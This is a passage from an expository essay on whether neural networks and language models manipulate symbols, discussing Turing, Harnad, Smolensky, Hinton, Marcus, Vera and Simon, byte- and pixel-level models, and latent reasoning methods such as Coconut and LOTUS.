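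The cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. Adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10^20 from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a difference in the last bit can then change which of two nearly tied tokens has the higher score. When Thinking Machines Lab made the order independent of the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26.

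Outputs can also vary with the type and number of chips, according to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). The paper's method fixes the order of the additions. In tests on three types of chip, it made the results of the network's matrix multiplications identical to the last bit.

The 80 answers are consistent with the view that the model turns strings into strings. The server would give the same answers again if it received the same requests in the same batches, so its input is everybody's requests together, and each user sees only their own. If anything, the experiment supports describing the network in terms of bits. A description of the bit patterns and the order of the operations can explain why eight answers said "New York City", while a description in terms of real numbers can't, because the order in which real numbers are added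 makes no difference to the sum.

### The hardware claim in numbers

A large network's vectors look nothing like symbols, but a computer can store only a finite number of different ones. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each takes up 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, so it has at most 2^65,536 possible states, a number with 19,729 digits.

Turing's limits on the clerk suggest treating the vector as a string of 65,536 symbols from an alphabet of two. We could instead call each of its possible states a single symbol, but no clerk could tell so many marks apart at a glance. The operations on the vector also fit Turing's account. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and rounding the result turns a pair of bit patterns into a third, and a table with 2^32 rows, about 4.3 billion, could list every case. Chips use logic gates instead of a table but get the same results. A clerk with enough paper and time could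 therefore run a language model by looking only at the shapes of 0s and 1s.

The bit patterns also pass Harnad's replacement test. If engineers swapped the bit patterns for 0.5 and 3 throughout the machine, including in the stored weights and the circuits for multiplying and adding, the machine would still print the same text. This is compatible with Chalmers's point about swapping a network's pattern for an elephant with its pattern for a dog. The elephant and dog patterns have their effects through the sizes of their numbers, which stay the same whichever bit patterns encode them.

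The hardware claim is therefore true of every network that runs on a digital computer. But the argument for it doesn't depend on language or anything else the network might represent, so it applies equally to a network with random weights.

### Harnad's three relations between networks and symbol systems

Harnad distinguishes three ways a neural network can relate to a symbol system. A symbol system can simulate a network, as when a program on an ordinary computer calculates the activations from the weights. A network can implement a symbol system, as when someone wires its units to carry out a Turing machine's table. Or a network can be a physical object with many connected units active at once, and some of its abilities may depend on that physical form.

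Today's language models are simulations in this sense. Their chips perform many operations at once, but the operations are on bits, and one slow processor would produce the same text if it did the additions in the same order. Harnad concluded that a symbol system can do whatever a simulated network can do, because the simulation is a symbol system.

This leaves open whether the simulated network implements a symbol system of its own. Harnad distinguishes using a network as hardware for symbols from training a network until it becomes a symbol system. If training has turned a language model into a symbol system, there are symbols at two levels: the bits with which the computer simulates the network, and the symbols that the network's vectors carry. Otherwise, the bits are the only symbols. The hardware claim is true in both cases, so it can't be evidence for the representation claim.

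Harnad uses a variant of Searle's Chinese Room to consider whether a network's physical form could matter to whether it understands. He describes three rooms that answer letters in Chinese equally well. The first contains a physical network whose units all work at once, the second a computer simulating the network, and the third Searle, doing the simulation by hand. Searle doesn't understand Chinese, and Harnad infers that the computer doesn't either, since it follows the same program. Anyone who thinks the physical network does understand would have to explain why it matters that its units work at the same time, and Harnad knows of no good explanation.

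His argument is about understanding, but part of it applies here. If a network's units have finitely many states and change in steps, the result is the same whether they change together or a clerk works through them one by one. So running in parallel doesn't by itself mean that a network does more than manipulate symbols, though using continuous quantities might.

### Networks with exact real-number weights

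Cartuyvels, Spinks and Moens (2021), in *Discrete and continuous representations and processing in deep learning*, define a continuous representation as a variable that can take any value in a connected region of the real numbers. By this definition, no variable in a digital computer is continuous, because there are gaps between the values it can store. But mathematicians can study networks whose values have no gaps, and Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog Computation via Neural Networks*, proved that such networks can do things that no Turing machine can.

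Their networks have a fixed number of units and feed their activations back into themselves, so they can run for as many steps as a problem needs. How much they can do depends on the weights. If the weights are whole numbers, the network has finitely many states and is weaker than a Turing machine. If the weights are fractions, it can match a Turing machine, because the digits of a single activation can hold the contents of a tape. Balcázar, Gavaldà and colleagues (1993), in *Some Structural Complexity Aspects of Neural Computation*, note that networks with fractional weights can solve the same problems in polynomial time as Turing machines can. Polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length.

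Arbitrary real weights add more computing power because a real number can have infinitely many digits that no program could generate. Suppose a weight *w* between 0 and 1 is written in base 4, and its *n*th digit is 3 if program *n* halts when its input is *n*, and 1 if it runs forever. Then *w* contains the solution to the halting problem for every program, and a few simple units can read it out. One unit computes 4*w* − 2, replacing any result below 0 with 0 and any result above 1 with 1. Its output is 1 if the first digit is 3 and 0 if the first digit is 1. Another unit subtracts twice that output from 4*w* − 1, which removes the first digit and moves the others up one place.

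If the digits are 3, 1, 3, for example, *w* is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375. Then 4*w* − 2 is 1.4375, which the cut-off reduces to 1, so program 1 halts. The remainder is 3.4375 − 1 − 2 = 0.4375. Repeating the procedure gives 1.75 − 2 = −0.25, which the cut-off raises to 0, so program 2 runs forever. The new remainder is 0.75, and that gives 1 for program 3. (Using only the digits 1 and 3 leaves a gap between the two cases, so a unit that can only multiply, add and cut off is able to tell them apart.)

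If the input is a row of *n* strokes, the network can remove one digit per stroke and then read the *n*th answer. It takes a number of steps proportional to *n* to solve a problem that no Turing machine can solve at all.

The same idea explains the general result. A weight could store the answers to any yes-or-no question about strings, with one digit per string, but there are 2^*n* strings of *n* bits, so the network might need about 2^*n* steps to reach the right digit. This is why Siegelmann and Sontag found no limit to what their networks can compute in exponential time. In polynomial time, a network can use far fewer digits, and its power is exactly that of "non-uniform" circuits, which are families with a separate circuit for each input length. There need not be any procedure for designing these circuits.

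The extra power comes from the weight, much as it came from the extra digit in the earlier encoding trick. Somebody would have to put the answers in the weight, and no program could work them out. Training is itself a program, so unless the answers were already in its data, it could only produce weights that a Turing machine could also produce, even with unlimited precision.

Rounding on real hardware removes the excess. A 16-bit weight has at most 65,536 possible values, so it can store at most sixteen yes-or-no answers. If the hardware also rounds the activations, a network of fixed size has finitely many states, and a Turing machine can simulate it. An analogue device wouldn't round its weights, but it would have noise, and if the noise disturbs the sixth decimal place, the output can't reliably depend on the twentieth.

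The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that any network in use goes beyond symbol manipulation. It does mean that we should limit the hardware claim to the networks people run, which are symbol systems because of the computers they run on. The mathematical definition of a neural network allows any real numbers as weights, and nothing in that definition makes a network a symbol system.

### Bytes in pictures and bytes in text

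The boundary claim depends on what a network takes as input, and many networks take inputs other than words. Each pixel in a 224 by 224 colour image has a red, a green and a blue brightness value, and each value is a whole number from 0 to 255. The image is therefore a string of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 bytes from an alphabet of 256, which seems as symbolic as text.

But the network doesn't treat the bytes as symbols. Baptista and colleagues note that although pixel values are integers, vision models in practice treat them as continuous quantities. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. CLIP divides the image into a 7 by 7 grid of squares, each 32 pixels wide and containing 3,072 bytes, and turns each square into a vector of 768 numbers. It computes each number by multiplying every brightness value in the square by a weight and adding up the results. CLIP has no vocabulary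 of squares, and couldn't have one, because 256^3,072 different squares are possible.

A programmer can also write a vocabulary lookup as a multiplication, by representing each token as a list of 0s with a single 1 and multiplying the list by the table of embeddings. The replacement test shows why the two cases still differ. If we shuffle the integers that stand for tokens and reorder the rows of the table to match, the model's behaviour doesn't change. If we instead shuffle the brightness values, so that 100 becomes 7 and 101 becomes 230, no new weights for the projection would make up for the change, because the network relied on 100 and 101 being close together.

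So the bytes of an image are marks from a finite set, but they aren't arbitrary. They therefore aren't symbols as defined here, and the boundary claim is false of image input. The same is true when a chatbot accepts a picture. In the common design that Baptista and colleagues describe, an image encoder turns the picture into vectors, and a second small network converts these to the size the language model uses for tokens. The converted vectors enter the model alongside the embeddings of the question's words, but they don't have to match the embedding of any item in the vocabulary.

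Engineers can also encode images as symbols from a fixed vocabulary. *LongCat-Next* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a model that uses this method. An encoder turns parts of the image into vectors, and the system replaces each vector with eight code numbers, each from a list of 16,384. The first code identifies the vector on its list that is closest to the original, the second identifies the one closest to the remaining error, and so on. With single numbers in place of vectors, 7.3 might become 5 from the first list and 2 from the second, leaving an error of 0.3. Eight codes allow 2^112 combinations, or about 5 × 10^33.

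The language model receives only the codes, not the original vectors. It looks up an embedding for each code, and these embeddings start out random and change during training, as those for words do. The codes are therefore arbitrary labels and pass the replacement test. The system turns sound into codes by a similar method, and it can also produce codes that other networks turn back into pictures or speech. LongCat-Next scored 83.1 on MathVista, a test of mathematical problems with pictures. This was higher than any of the models it was compared with, including one designed specifically for vision, although many researchers had expected such codes to lose too much detail for a model to understand images well. For this model, the boundary claim is true of pictures if we draw the boundary around the language model, but not if we draw it around the whole system, because that includes the encoder,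 which starts from brightness values in the usual way.

Text models can also use bytes in place of tokens. *Scratchpad Patching* (2026) defines a byte-level model as one in which each input is one of 256 values and the output is a probability distribution over the next byte. These bytes have the same range as those in an image, but a model that looks up an embedding for each one treats them as labels. Byte 65 stands for "A" and byte 66 for "B", and the lookup doesn't use the fact that 66 is larger. Whether a byte is a symbol for a network therefore depends on how the network uses it.

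Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *One Byte, One Token*, converted an existing language model, Qwen3.8-27B, to work with bytes. They cut its vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384 (the 256 bytes, some special markers and spare places), kept the rest of the network, and trained it further for about a week on eight processors. Without the step-by-step "thinking" that such models can do before they answer, the new model did about as well as the original on four of seven general tests, including ones for mathematics and programming. It scored four to six points lower on some others. It wrote Chinese about a quarter as fast because it needed several steps for each token of the original.

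The new model was better at questions about spelling, scoring 84.0 on one English test where the original model scored 75.2. That makes sense if tokens are arbitrary labels, because the integer for a whole word contains no information about its letters. The original model had to learn spelling indirectly, while the byte model receives each letter separately. The experiment also illustrates Turing's remark that we can treat 17 as one symbol or two. The choice of alphabet affects speed and some abilities, but much the same network can work with either.

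Some byte models make the boundary less clear. The Byte Latent Transformer, which *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (2026) aims to speed up, groups bytes into patches of about four on average. A small auxiliary model estimates how hard each next byte is to predict, and predictable stretches form longer patches. The largest part of the network then processes one vector per patch. The whole system takes in bytes and puts out bytes, but this largest part has no fixed vocabulary for its inputs or outputs.

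### Text as pictures and predictions as vectors

A network can also read text without receiving any characters. In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) gave a language model pictures of pages. In one setting, the system divides a page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches and compresses them into 256 vectors. (Wei and colleagues call the vectors "vision tokens", though they don't come from a vocabulary.) The model then writes out the text in ordinary tokens. It got about 97 per cent of the text right when the page had fewer than ten text tokens for each vector, and about 60 per cent when there were twenty.

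Some of this accuracy came from guessing. Liang, Ying and colleagues altered the sentences and words so that they no longer made sense, and accuracy fell from about 90 per cent to 20 (*Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, 2026). The model had evidently relied on its knowledge of which words tend to follow which, so the high scores overstate how much of the text the vectors contain.

Other researchers have built language models that take in all their text as images. *One Image, No Tokens* (2026) tests the idea on Chinese, with pictures of the writing in place of token numbers, and *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models* (2026) studies it across languages, scripts and model sizes. According to the second paper, such models can use visual similarities between characters, which byte-level models can't. These models take in symbols as pictures, which makes them an odd case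 for a definition that says the rules depend only on the symbols' shapes. On Harnad's account, any other set of distinct shapes would do as well, but for a pixel model it matters how much two characters look alike.

On the output side, *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model called CALM that predicts vectors instead of tokens, to produce more text at each step. A token from a vocabulary of 32,768 carries 15 bits of information, so a vocabulary with an entry for every possible run of four tokens would need 2^60 entries, about a billion billion. CALM uses a vector of 128 numbers for each run of four tokens. At each step, the network combines its final vector with random noise to produce the next 128 numbers, without calculating a probability for each possible result. A separate decoder then turns the numbers into four tokens.

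The decoder still recovers over 99.9 per cent of tokens when random errors of about 0.3 are added to the numbers, so it maps a whole region of nearby vectors to the same four tokens. Turing's clerk similarly has to read every handwritten 7 as a 7, even though no two are identical.

CALM also converts its output back to tokens before every new step. Shao and colleagues first tried feeding the predicted vector straight back into the network, but the results were noticeably worse. They suggest that the network could not easily unpack such a compact vector. In the final design, the decoded tokens become the next input, so CALM still computes from symbols to symbols at each step, four tokens at a time. This version performed about as well as strong conventional models and needed less computation.

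Several models work with vectors for longer before converting them to tokens. The model in *Projected Autoregression* (2026) predicts a vector for each position and keeps revising the last few. It converts a vector into a token only when it commits to that position, by comparing the vector with the embeddings in the vocabulary. The model in *Continuous Latent Diffusion Language Model* (2026) learns to generate text in a space of continuous vectors. The paper recommends this space because the mathematics of probability is more direct there, and denies that continuous representations are better in themselves. In a related model, *Cola2* (2026), one network generates a series of vectors block by block, another part of the system estimates how many tokens each vector covers, and a decoder produces the tokens. *Hierarchical Latent Prediction for Language Models* (2026) describes a more cautious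 approach, in which the network learns to predict vectors during training but produces ordinary tokens, one at a time, when in use.

All four of these models produce text as tokens, so the boundary claim is true of what a reader receives. The claim is less informative about how they generate it. In a conventional language model, every step of generation begins and ends with tokens, whereas in Cola2 the main generator maps vectors to vectors and the decoder produces the words.

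## The case that the symbols are only at the input and output

Hinton has long argued that words are the inputs and outputs of a network or a brain, and that the thinking in between happens in vectors. In *Geoffrey Hinton interview*, made for a DeepLearning.ai online course, he says early AI researchers saw strings of words go into a person and come out, and wrongly concluded that something like a string of words must lie in between. He finds this as silly as the idea that we must understand the layout of a room in pixels. Pixels come in through the eyes, and could come out if we had a printer attached to us, but "what's in between isn't pixels".

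### Hinton's argument

Elsewhere in the interview, Hinton explains how a computer could show a scene from a new viewpoint. It should turn the pixels into coordinates, multiply the coordinates by a matrix, and turn the result back into pixels. Suppose the corner of a table is at (3, 1, 2), where the middle number is its height, and we rotate the scene a quarter turn around the vertical axis. The rule that changes (x, y, z) to (−z, y, x) moves the corner to (−2, 1, 3), and it works for every other point too. No comparable rule works on pixels, because a pixel's brightness doesn't show how far away the object is. A system whose input and output are pixels can therefore do better by using a different representation in between.

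The comparison shows that we can't infer what is inside a system from what enters and leaves it, but it doesn't show that there are no symbols inside. A pocket calculator takes in and displays numerals, and it also manipulates symbols in between. Hinton needs evidence from neural networks to show that language works differently.

One of his examples is a small network from the 1980s that learned about family trees. It was trained on triples such as "Mary has mother Victoria" and had to predict the last word from the first two. After training, the vectors for the people contained features that nobody had entered, such as nationality, generation and branch of the family. If one number in a vector encodes a person's generation, for example, "has mother" can move it up by one for everybody. The network had turned relations between symbols into features, which it could use to infer further relations.

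Hinton (2021), in *How to represent part-whole hierarchies in a neural network*, doesn't regard such vectors as symbols, because they aren't arbitrary. A conventional program might represent a face as a tree, with an arbitrary label or memory address for the nose. In GLOM, an imaginary vision system that Hinton uses to present his ideas, a network calculates the vector for the nose from the vector for the face and a location in the image, so the nose vector can't be arbitrary. Hinton doesn't object to the tree structure, which GLOM still represents by having all the locations that belong to the same part share the same vector.

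Hinton has also moved away from the claim that what lies between input and output is "nothing like a string of words". In a later podcast, Sana's *Geoffrey Hinton*, he says that people do process symbols, though "not at all in the way people thought", which was by rules that only check whether two symbols match. He now thinks that each symbol keeps its own vector, which context enriches, and that these vectors interact to predict the vector for the next symbol. He still rejects the old view that thinking means applying rules of inference to sentences in a tidied-up logical language. He also rejects the view that language disappears once it is inside the head, as it did in some translation programs of about 2014, which condensed a whole sentence into a single "thought vector" and produced the translation from it.

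This later view is closer to how language models work. A model's grid keeps one row per token, in the same order as the text, from input to output. But a row's contents also depend on context, so the row for "bank" will hold different numbers after "river" than after "savings".

LeCun and Bengio hold a similar position. Bengio and colleagues write that a symbol in logic-based AI gets its meaning from its relations to other symbols and lacks the graded similarity that embeddings have. They share many of the goals of logic-based AI, including step-by-step reasoning and the handling of variables, types and instances, but they want networks to achieve them with real-valued vectors. One reason is that training by backpropagation relies on small changes to the weights making small changes to the output, and replacing one symbol with another is a jump.

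In *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence* (2022), LeCun and Jacob Browning, a philosopher who works on AI, extended the argument to the question of where symbols come from. They agree that some reasoning requires exact rules, since (3 − 2) − 1 is 0 but 3 − (2 − 1) is 2. But they think people learn such rules, as children do at school, and that symbols began as inventions for communicating and coordinating work. On this view, the words and sums we go through in our heads come from speech and written arithmetic. If so, a network would need to learn to use symbols correctly in the world, and it could do so without having symbols inside.

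### Smolensky's subsymbolic level

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, separates the conscious following of rules from intuition, which for him includes perception, fluent speech and most of what experts do. A physics student who applies "energy is conserved" step by step is consciously following a rule. Rules in words suit knowledge that a culture has to pass on, because many people can read them, check one another's results and apply them with little experience. Smolensky accepts Turing's theory as an account of conscious rule-following, which is what Turing's clerk does. But he sees no reason to assume that intuition works the same way, only unconsciously.

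In Smolensky's account of intuition, the state of the system is a vector with one number for each unit, and an equation determines how the vector changes. The weights in the equation hold the system's knowledge. As in Chalmers's elephant example, a concept is a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. Smolensky calls the activity of a single unit a subsymbol, because it corresponds to part of what a symbol would represent. A network that David Rumelhart and James McClelland built to form the past tense of English verbs represents "go" as a pattern over many units, none of which stands for the whole word. The units represent features of its sound, such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

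A rule can describe such a network even if the network doesn't contain the rule. Suppose a much simpler network decides whether to add "-ed" to a verb. It starts with a score of 2, subtracts the activation of a unit that responds to a short "i", and subtracts 1.2 times the activation of a unit that responds to a final "ng". If the result is above zero, it adds "-ed".

| Verb | Short "i" | Final "ng" | Score | Adds "-ed"? |
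|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | 0 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| fill | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| bang | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | yes |
| sing | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | no |

"Add -ed unless the verb ends in -ing" is only an approximate summary of this. If somebody pronounces "sing" with a slightly different vowel, which activates the first unit at only 0.7, the score is 2 − 0.7 − 1.2 = 0.1, and the network produces "singed". We can predict this exactly from the arithmetic, but not from the summary, which leaves out degrees of activation.

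Smolensky hypothesizes that intuition in general is like this. He thinks descriptions in terms of concepts and rules will be incomplete, informal or approximate, and only a description of the individual units can be complete and precise. He compares explanations at the level of units to those of physics, where a system's state is also a set of numbers that change according to equations.

The hypothesis rules out reconciling networks with symbols by treating a network as just unusual hardware for a symbolic program. If such a program gave an exact and complete account of behaviour in terms of concepts, the network would merely be implementing it, which Smolensky says would be "a genuine defeat" for his approach. He is not troubled by the fact that a symbolic computer can simulate a network, because the symbols in the simulation stand for activations and weights, not for words or energy.

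In 1988 there was little evidence either way. Smolensky offered the account as a hypothesis, said it was far from clear that networks could manage high-level tasks at all, and expected a serious assessment to take at least another ten years. (He later developed tensor product representations, a method of encoding symbol structures in vectors.)

### Marcus's reply

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that some thinking requires operations over variables, regardless of what carries them out. His example in *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (Nautilus, 2018) is the equation x = y + 2. Binding y means giving it a value, such as 5, and the operation then adds 2 to get 7. Someone who understands the equation can apply it to any value of y, including one they have never come across.

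Some networks can't learn an operation that works on every value of a variable. Suppose a network has to repeat whatever word it receives, and it has one input unit and one output unit for every word. Each word then depends on its own weights. Training the network on "rose" and "lily" won't strengthen the link between the input and output units for "tulip", so the network won't learn to repeat "tulip". A second network might represent every word as a pattern over the same group of units and copy that pattern, unit by unit, onto another group. It would repeat any word it could represent, even one that wasn't in its training data. The group of units acts as a variable, the pattern as its value, and the copying as an operation.

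Marcus accepts that networks of the second kind are possible. In his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, he called them "implementational" because they have mechanisms that correspond to operations over variables. He called networks without such mechanisms "eliminative". He argued that the models that accounted for the facts about human language were implementational. He also suggested a way to build symbol manipulation out of neurons, using banks of units that each hold a code, much as a computer stores letters.

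Marcus bases his reply to Hinton on this. In a 2015 talk at Stanford called "Aetherial Symbols", Hinton compared the belief in formal symbolic reasoning to the belief that light needs an aether to travel through. Marcus, who was in the audience, thought Hinton was actually suggesting how to map hierarchies of symbols onto vectors. If a brain or a network does that, Marcus says, its symbols are real causes of what it does, and the vectors are how it implements them.

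The reply is convincing if the mapping is exact. In the network that copies patterns, for example, it makes no difference which words have similar patterns. But Hinton believes that we reason mainly by analogy, and that analogies depend on similar vectors having similar effects. If he is right, a description that treats the vectors as labels leaves out why the network gives the answers it does.

Part of the dispute is about what "symbol" means. Hinton usually means an arbitrary label, which is close to the definition used here. Marcus counts anything that fills the role of a symbol in operations over variables, and the vectors in a network could do that without being arbitrary.

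Marcus, in *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, replied to Browning and LeCun by distinguishing how a system acquires an ability from how the ability works. A network that learns to manipulate symbols is still manipulating them. He separates systems with symbol manipulation built in, such as programming languages, from systems that can learn it and systems that can't. In 2022 he put existing networks in the last group, noting that Minerva, a language model trained for mathematics, still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. Such evidence dates quickly as models improve, but the distinction between how an ability is acquired and how it works doesn't depend on it.

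### What remains in dispute

By 2022 the two sides agreed on more than their tone suggested. Both accepted that a language model has symbols at its input and output. Browning and LeCun wrote that everyone in deep learning considers symbol manipulation necessary for human-like AI, which Marcus called a "monumental concession". Marcus agreed that symbol manipulation could be learned, although he thought it more likely that people are born with it or with something that leads to it.

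They still disagreed about engineering. Marcus favours hybrids, which combine neural networks with symbol manipulation. Hinton compares this to a car manufacturer criticising electric motors for fifty years and then agreeing to use them to inject petrol into the engine.

Marcus and Smolensky disagree about what happens inside a network when it reasons correctly, which bears on the representation claim. On Marcus's account, at least some of the network's vectors and arithmetic should correspond exactly to variables, values and operations, so a symbolic description of those parts would predict everything they do, including their mistakes. On Smolensky's account, a symbolic description would fit most cases but fail in others, and the failures could be explained only by looking at the numbers, as with the mispronounced "sing". Marcus expects some parts of an intelligent system to map perfectly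 onto symbol manipulation and others not to.

A network's inputs and outputs could be symbols whether or not it also used symbols in between, so their presence there can't settle the question. The computer scientist Henry Kautz puts systems with symbols at both ends in their own category, whatever happens in the middle. One way to investigate is to remove some of the symbols a model uses while it works and see what happens.

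### Written and latent reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps as tokens before they answer, a method called chain of thought. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries less than 16 bits of information, while the final vector used to choose it can take up 65,536 bits, so most of what the vector might contain doesn't pass through the token.

The network also keeps vectors from earlier positions and uses them at later ones, but it calculated them from the text. If somebody erased the vectors and kept only the text, the model could recalculate them and carry on as before, apart from differences in rounding. The text works like the note that Turing's clerk leaves after each step.

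In latent reasoning, the model feeds vectors back into itself without converting them into tokens. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After the question, a special token switches the model into latent mode. The model then uses its final vector as the next input for a fixed number of steps, until another special token switches it back to writing. The text is no longer a complete record of what the model carries from step to step, because nobody could recover the vectors from the words on either side without running the latent steps again.

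The model learns this in stages. It first trains on complete written solutions. In the second stage, one or more vectors replace the first written step. In the third, vectors replace the first two steps, and so on. Training scores the model only on how well it predicts the remaining text, so the vectors don't have to encode the steps they replaced, as long as they help with that prediction.

Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on logic puzzles that require a search. Suppose that every A is a B, every A is a C, every B is a D and every C is an E, and the question is whether an A is an E or an F. A model that writes its reasoning has to choose between B and C straight away. If it writes "A is a B", it reaches D, which doesn't answer the question. A vector could give B and C a weight of 0.5 each, and the next vector could do the same for D and E. The candidates then include the answer, E, and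 the model has not had to guess. Computer scientists call this breadth-first search.

In the experiments, which used the small language model GPT-2, the version that reasoned in writing often invented links between concepts or followed a path to the wrong one. Coconut made fewer of these mistakes, generated far fewer tokens, and became more accurate as vectors replaced more of the written steps. Theory suggests that the advantage could grow with the size of the problem. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports a proof by other researchers that latent reasoning can find whether one point in a network leads to another in a number of steps proportional to the network's size. Written reasoning would need a number proportional to the square of the size, so a network of 100 points would take roughly 10,000 written steps,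 compared with roughly 100 latent ones.

It is less certain that Coconut searches in this way. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that altering Coconut's vectors had little effect on its later reasoning. It concludes that the model relied on its ordinary computation, and that the vectors tended to pick up superficial patterns in the data. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) likewise treats it as an assumption that a vector holds several candidate steps, and tests this on chess by intervening in the model. A model can therefore do well after its written steps are removed even if its vectors are not doing the work of those steps.

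Latent reasoning also fell further behind written reasoning as models grew, according to Fan and colleagues. They report that it could match written reasoning on mathematics in models as small as GPT-2, but that no earlier method did so in models with more than a billion weights. They give two reasons. Most methods still produced their vectors one after another, which limited the gain in speed. The vectors also lacked a clear target in training, so they could drift away from useful calculation. CODI, a 2025 method, partly addresses the second problem. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that CODI trains a model to match its internal vectors, at certain steps, to those of a teacher model that reasons in words.

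Fan and colleagues' own method, LOTUS, uses a more direct training target. It places a fixed number of blank positions between the question and the answer, and runs the network over all of them together several times, refining their vectors with each run. In training, each position has to predict one particular token of a written solution. In use, the model goes straight from these vectors to the answer without converting them into tokens.

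In a model with 3 billion weights, LOTUS came within one point of written reasoning on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics problems, and did better on average on kinds of mathematics tests it had not trained on. Its reasoning stage was 2.5 times as fast as written reasoning when the written solutions were short mathematical expressions, and 6.9 times as fast when they were ordinary sentences, which take more tokens. This is a good result for latent reasoning, but 3 billion weights is small for a language model today, and school mathematics is a narrow test.

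These experiments suggest that written steps serve several purposes, and that vectors can serve some of them instead. One purpose is to give the network more rounds of calculation before it answers. Hao and colleagues mention earlier research in which models did better on some problems after producing meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. The dots were always the same, so they can't have helped by recording results. Such filler helps mainly with problems that split into parts the network can work on at the same time, so it can't replace written reasoning in general.

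The symbols also carry results from one step to the next. LOTUS suggests that vectors can do this about as well as tokens, at least on school mathematics. However, all three methods depended on written solutions in training, even where the trained model could do without them. Coconut starts with them, CODI learns from a teacher that produces them, and Fan and colleagues found that LOTUS needed its token-by-token targets to work well.

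The vectors in LOTUS are also easier to interpret than Coconut's, which *Do Latent Tokens Think?* found to lie far from the embeddings of any words. When Fan and colleagues converted the LOTUS vectors into tokens, they recovered most of the written steps. Marcus could take this as evidence that the model still reasons with symbols but stores them in another form. But the vectors also gave some probability to other valid steps that were not in the training solutions, and a single token can't do that. One could test whether this extra information matters by replacing each vector with a standard one for its most likely token. If the answers got worse, the model must have been using something that the tokens leave out. Otherwise, the tokens would be enough to explain the answers.

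## The case that the description is too broad to say anything about neural networks

Some critics accept that the symbolic description is true of neural networks, but object that it is true of nearly everything else as well. If a cat, a vending machine and a language model all manipulate symbols, we learn very little about the language model by saying that it does. This objection was central to a dispute in the journal *Cognitive Science* in 1993 and 1994, which was partly about a small neural network that steered a vehicle.

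### Vera and Simon's definition of a symbol

In the 1980s, some researchers began to doubt that everyday intelligent behaviour depends on manipulating symbols. Their approach, situated action, emphasised quick responses to the surroundings over plans and internal models. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, replied that systems built this way were still symbol systems. They were defending the physical symbol system hypothesis, which Simon and Newell had proposed in 1976.

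For Vera and Simon, a symbol is a pattern that meets two conditions. The system using it must be able to tell whether it matches another pattern and act on the result. The pattern must also designate something, meaning the system can use it to access an object and then affect the object or be affected by it. Seeing a cat, for example, might create a symbol in memory that designates the cat, and another symbol might designate petting it. Symbols needn't be words, and nobody has to be conscious of them. Vera and Simon count the information in DNA as symbolic and see no reason why a neuron's activation shouldn't be a symbol too.

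This is much wider than the definition used so far. It doesn't require a finite alphabet, or shapes that are arbitrary in relation to what they stand for.

Vera and Simon argued in part that a symbolic program can work without plans. Their example was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a disk on a smaller one. A conventional program keeps a list of goals in memory. Vera and Simon describe a program that instead checks the current positions of the disks. It finds the largest disk that is not yet on the goal peg and moves it there if it can. Otherwise it finds the largest disk in the way and tries to move that one to the remaining peg. With two disks, it moves the small one aside, then the large one to the goal, then the small one on top. If somebody rearranges the disks halfway through,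 the program continues from the new position. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that symbolic programs always need elaborate plans.

Vera and Simon also had a good answer about Pengi, a program by Philip Agre and David Chapman that plays a video game in which bees chase a penguin. Pengi keeps track of "the-bee-that-is-chasing-me", which may be one bee now and another a moment later. Agre and Chapman argued that this wasn't a symbol in the traditional sense, because it wasn't a variable tied to a particular object. Vera and Simon replied that by this reasoning "that bee" and "she" wouldn't be symbols either.

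The robots that Rodney Brooks built at MIT, which he called Creatures, are a harder case. They wandered around offices without a central map. Their lowest layer of control kept them from bumping into things. Every second, sonar sensors measured the distance to nearby objects in various directions. If something was straight ahead, one component sent a command to halt. Another treated each reading as a force pushing the robot away and added the forces up. For example, a force of 3 to the south and a force of 4 to the west would add up to a force of 5 towards the south-west. If the total was above a threshold, the robot turned in that direction. Higher layers made the robot wander and explore, and could override the lower ones.

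Vera and Simon call these robots "very good examples of orthodox symbol systems" because the robots convert sensory information into symbols, process them, and produce further symbols that determine how the robot moves. They go further with reflexes, writing that even if a connection between a stimulus and a response is wired in, the incoming nerve impulse denotes whatever produced the stimulus, and the outgoing signal denotes the action.

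### The network that steered Navlab

Navlab was a robot vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University, where Vera and Simon also worked. It had a video camera, a laser rangefinder and other sensors. It drove itself at 8 to 10 miles per hour along a half-mile suburban route with three intersections, and later went faster than 40 on a public highway. ALVINN, a neural network developed by Dean Pomerleau, steered one version.

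A version that Pomerleau described in 1991 took in a camera image reduced to 30 by 32 pixels, with one input unit for each of the 960 pixels. Each input unit was connected to all five units in a middle layer, and each of those was connected to all 30 output units. The network therefore had 960 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950 weights, not counting a few constants. The output units stood for steering directions, in order from sharp left to sharp right. While a person drove the vehicle, the network learned to match each image of the road to the driver's steering.

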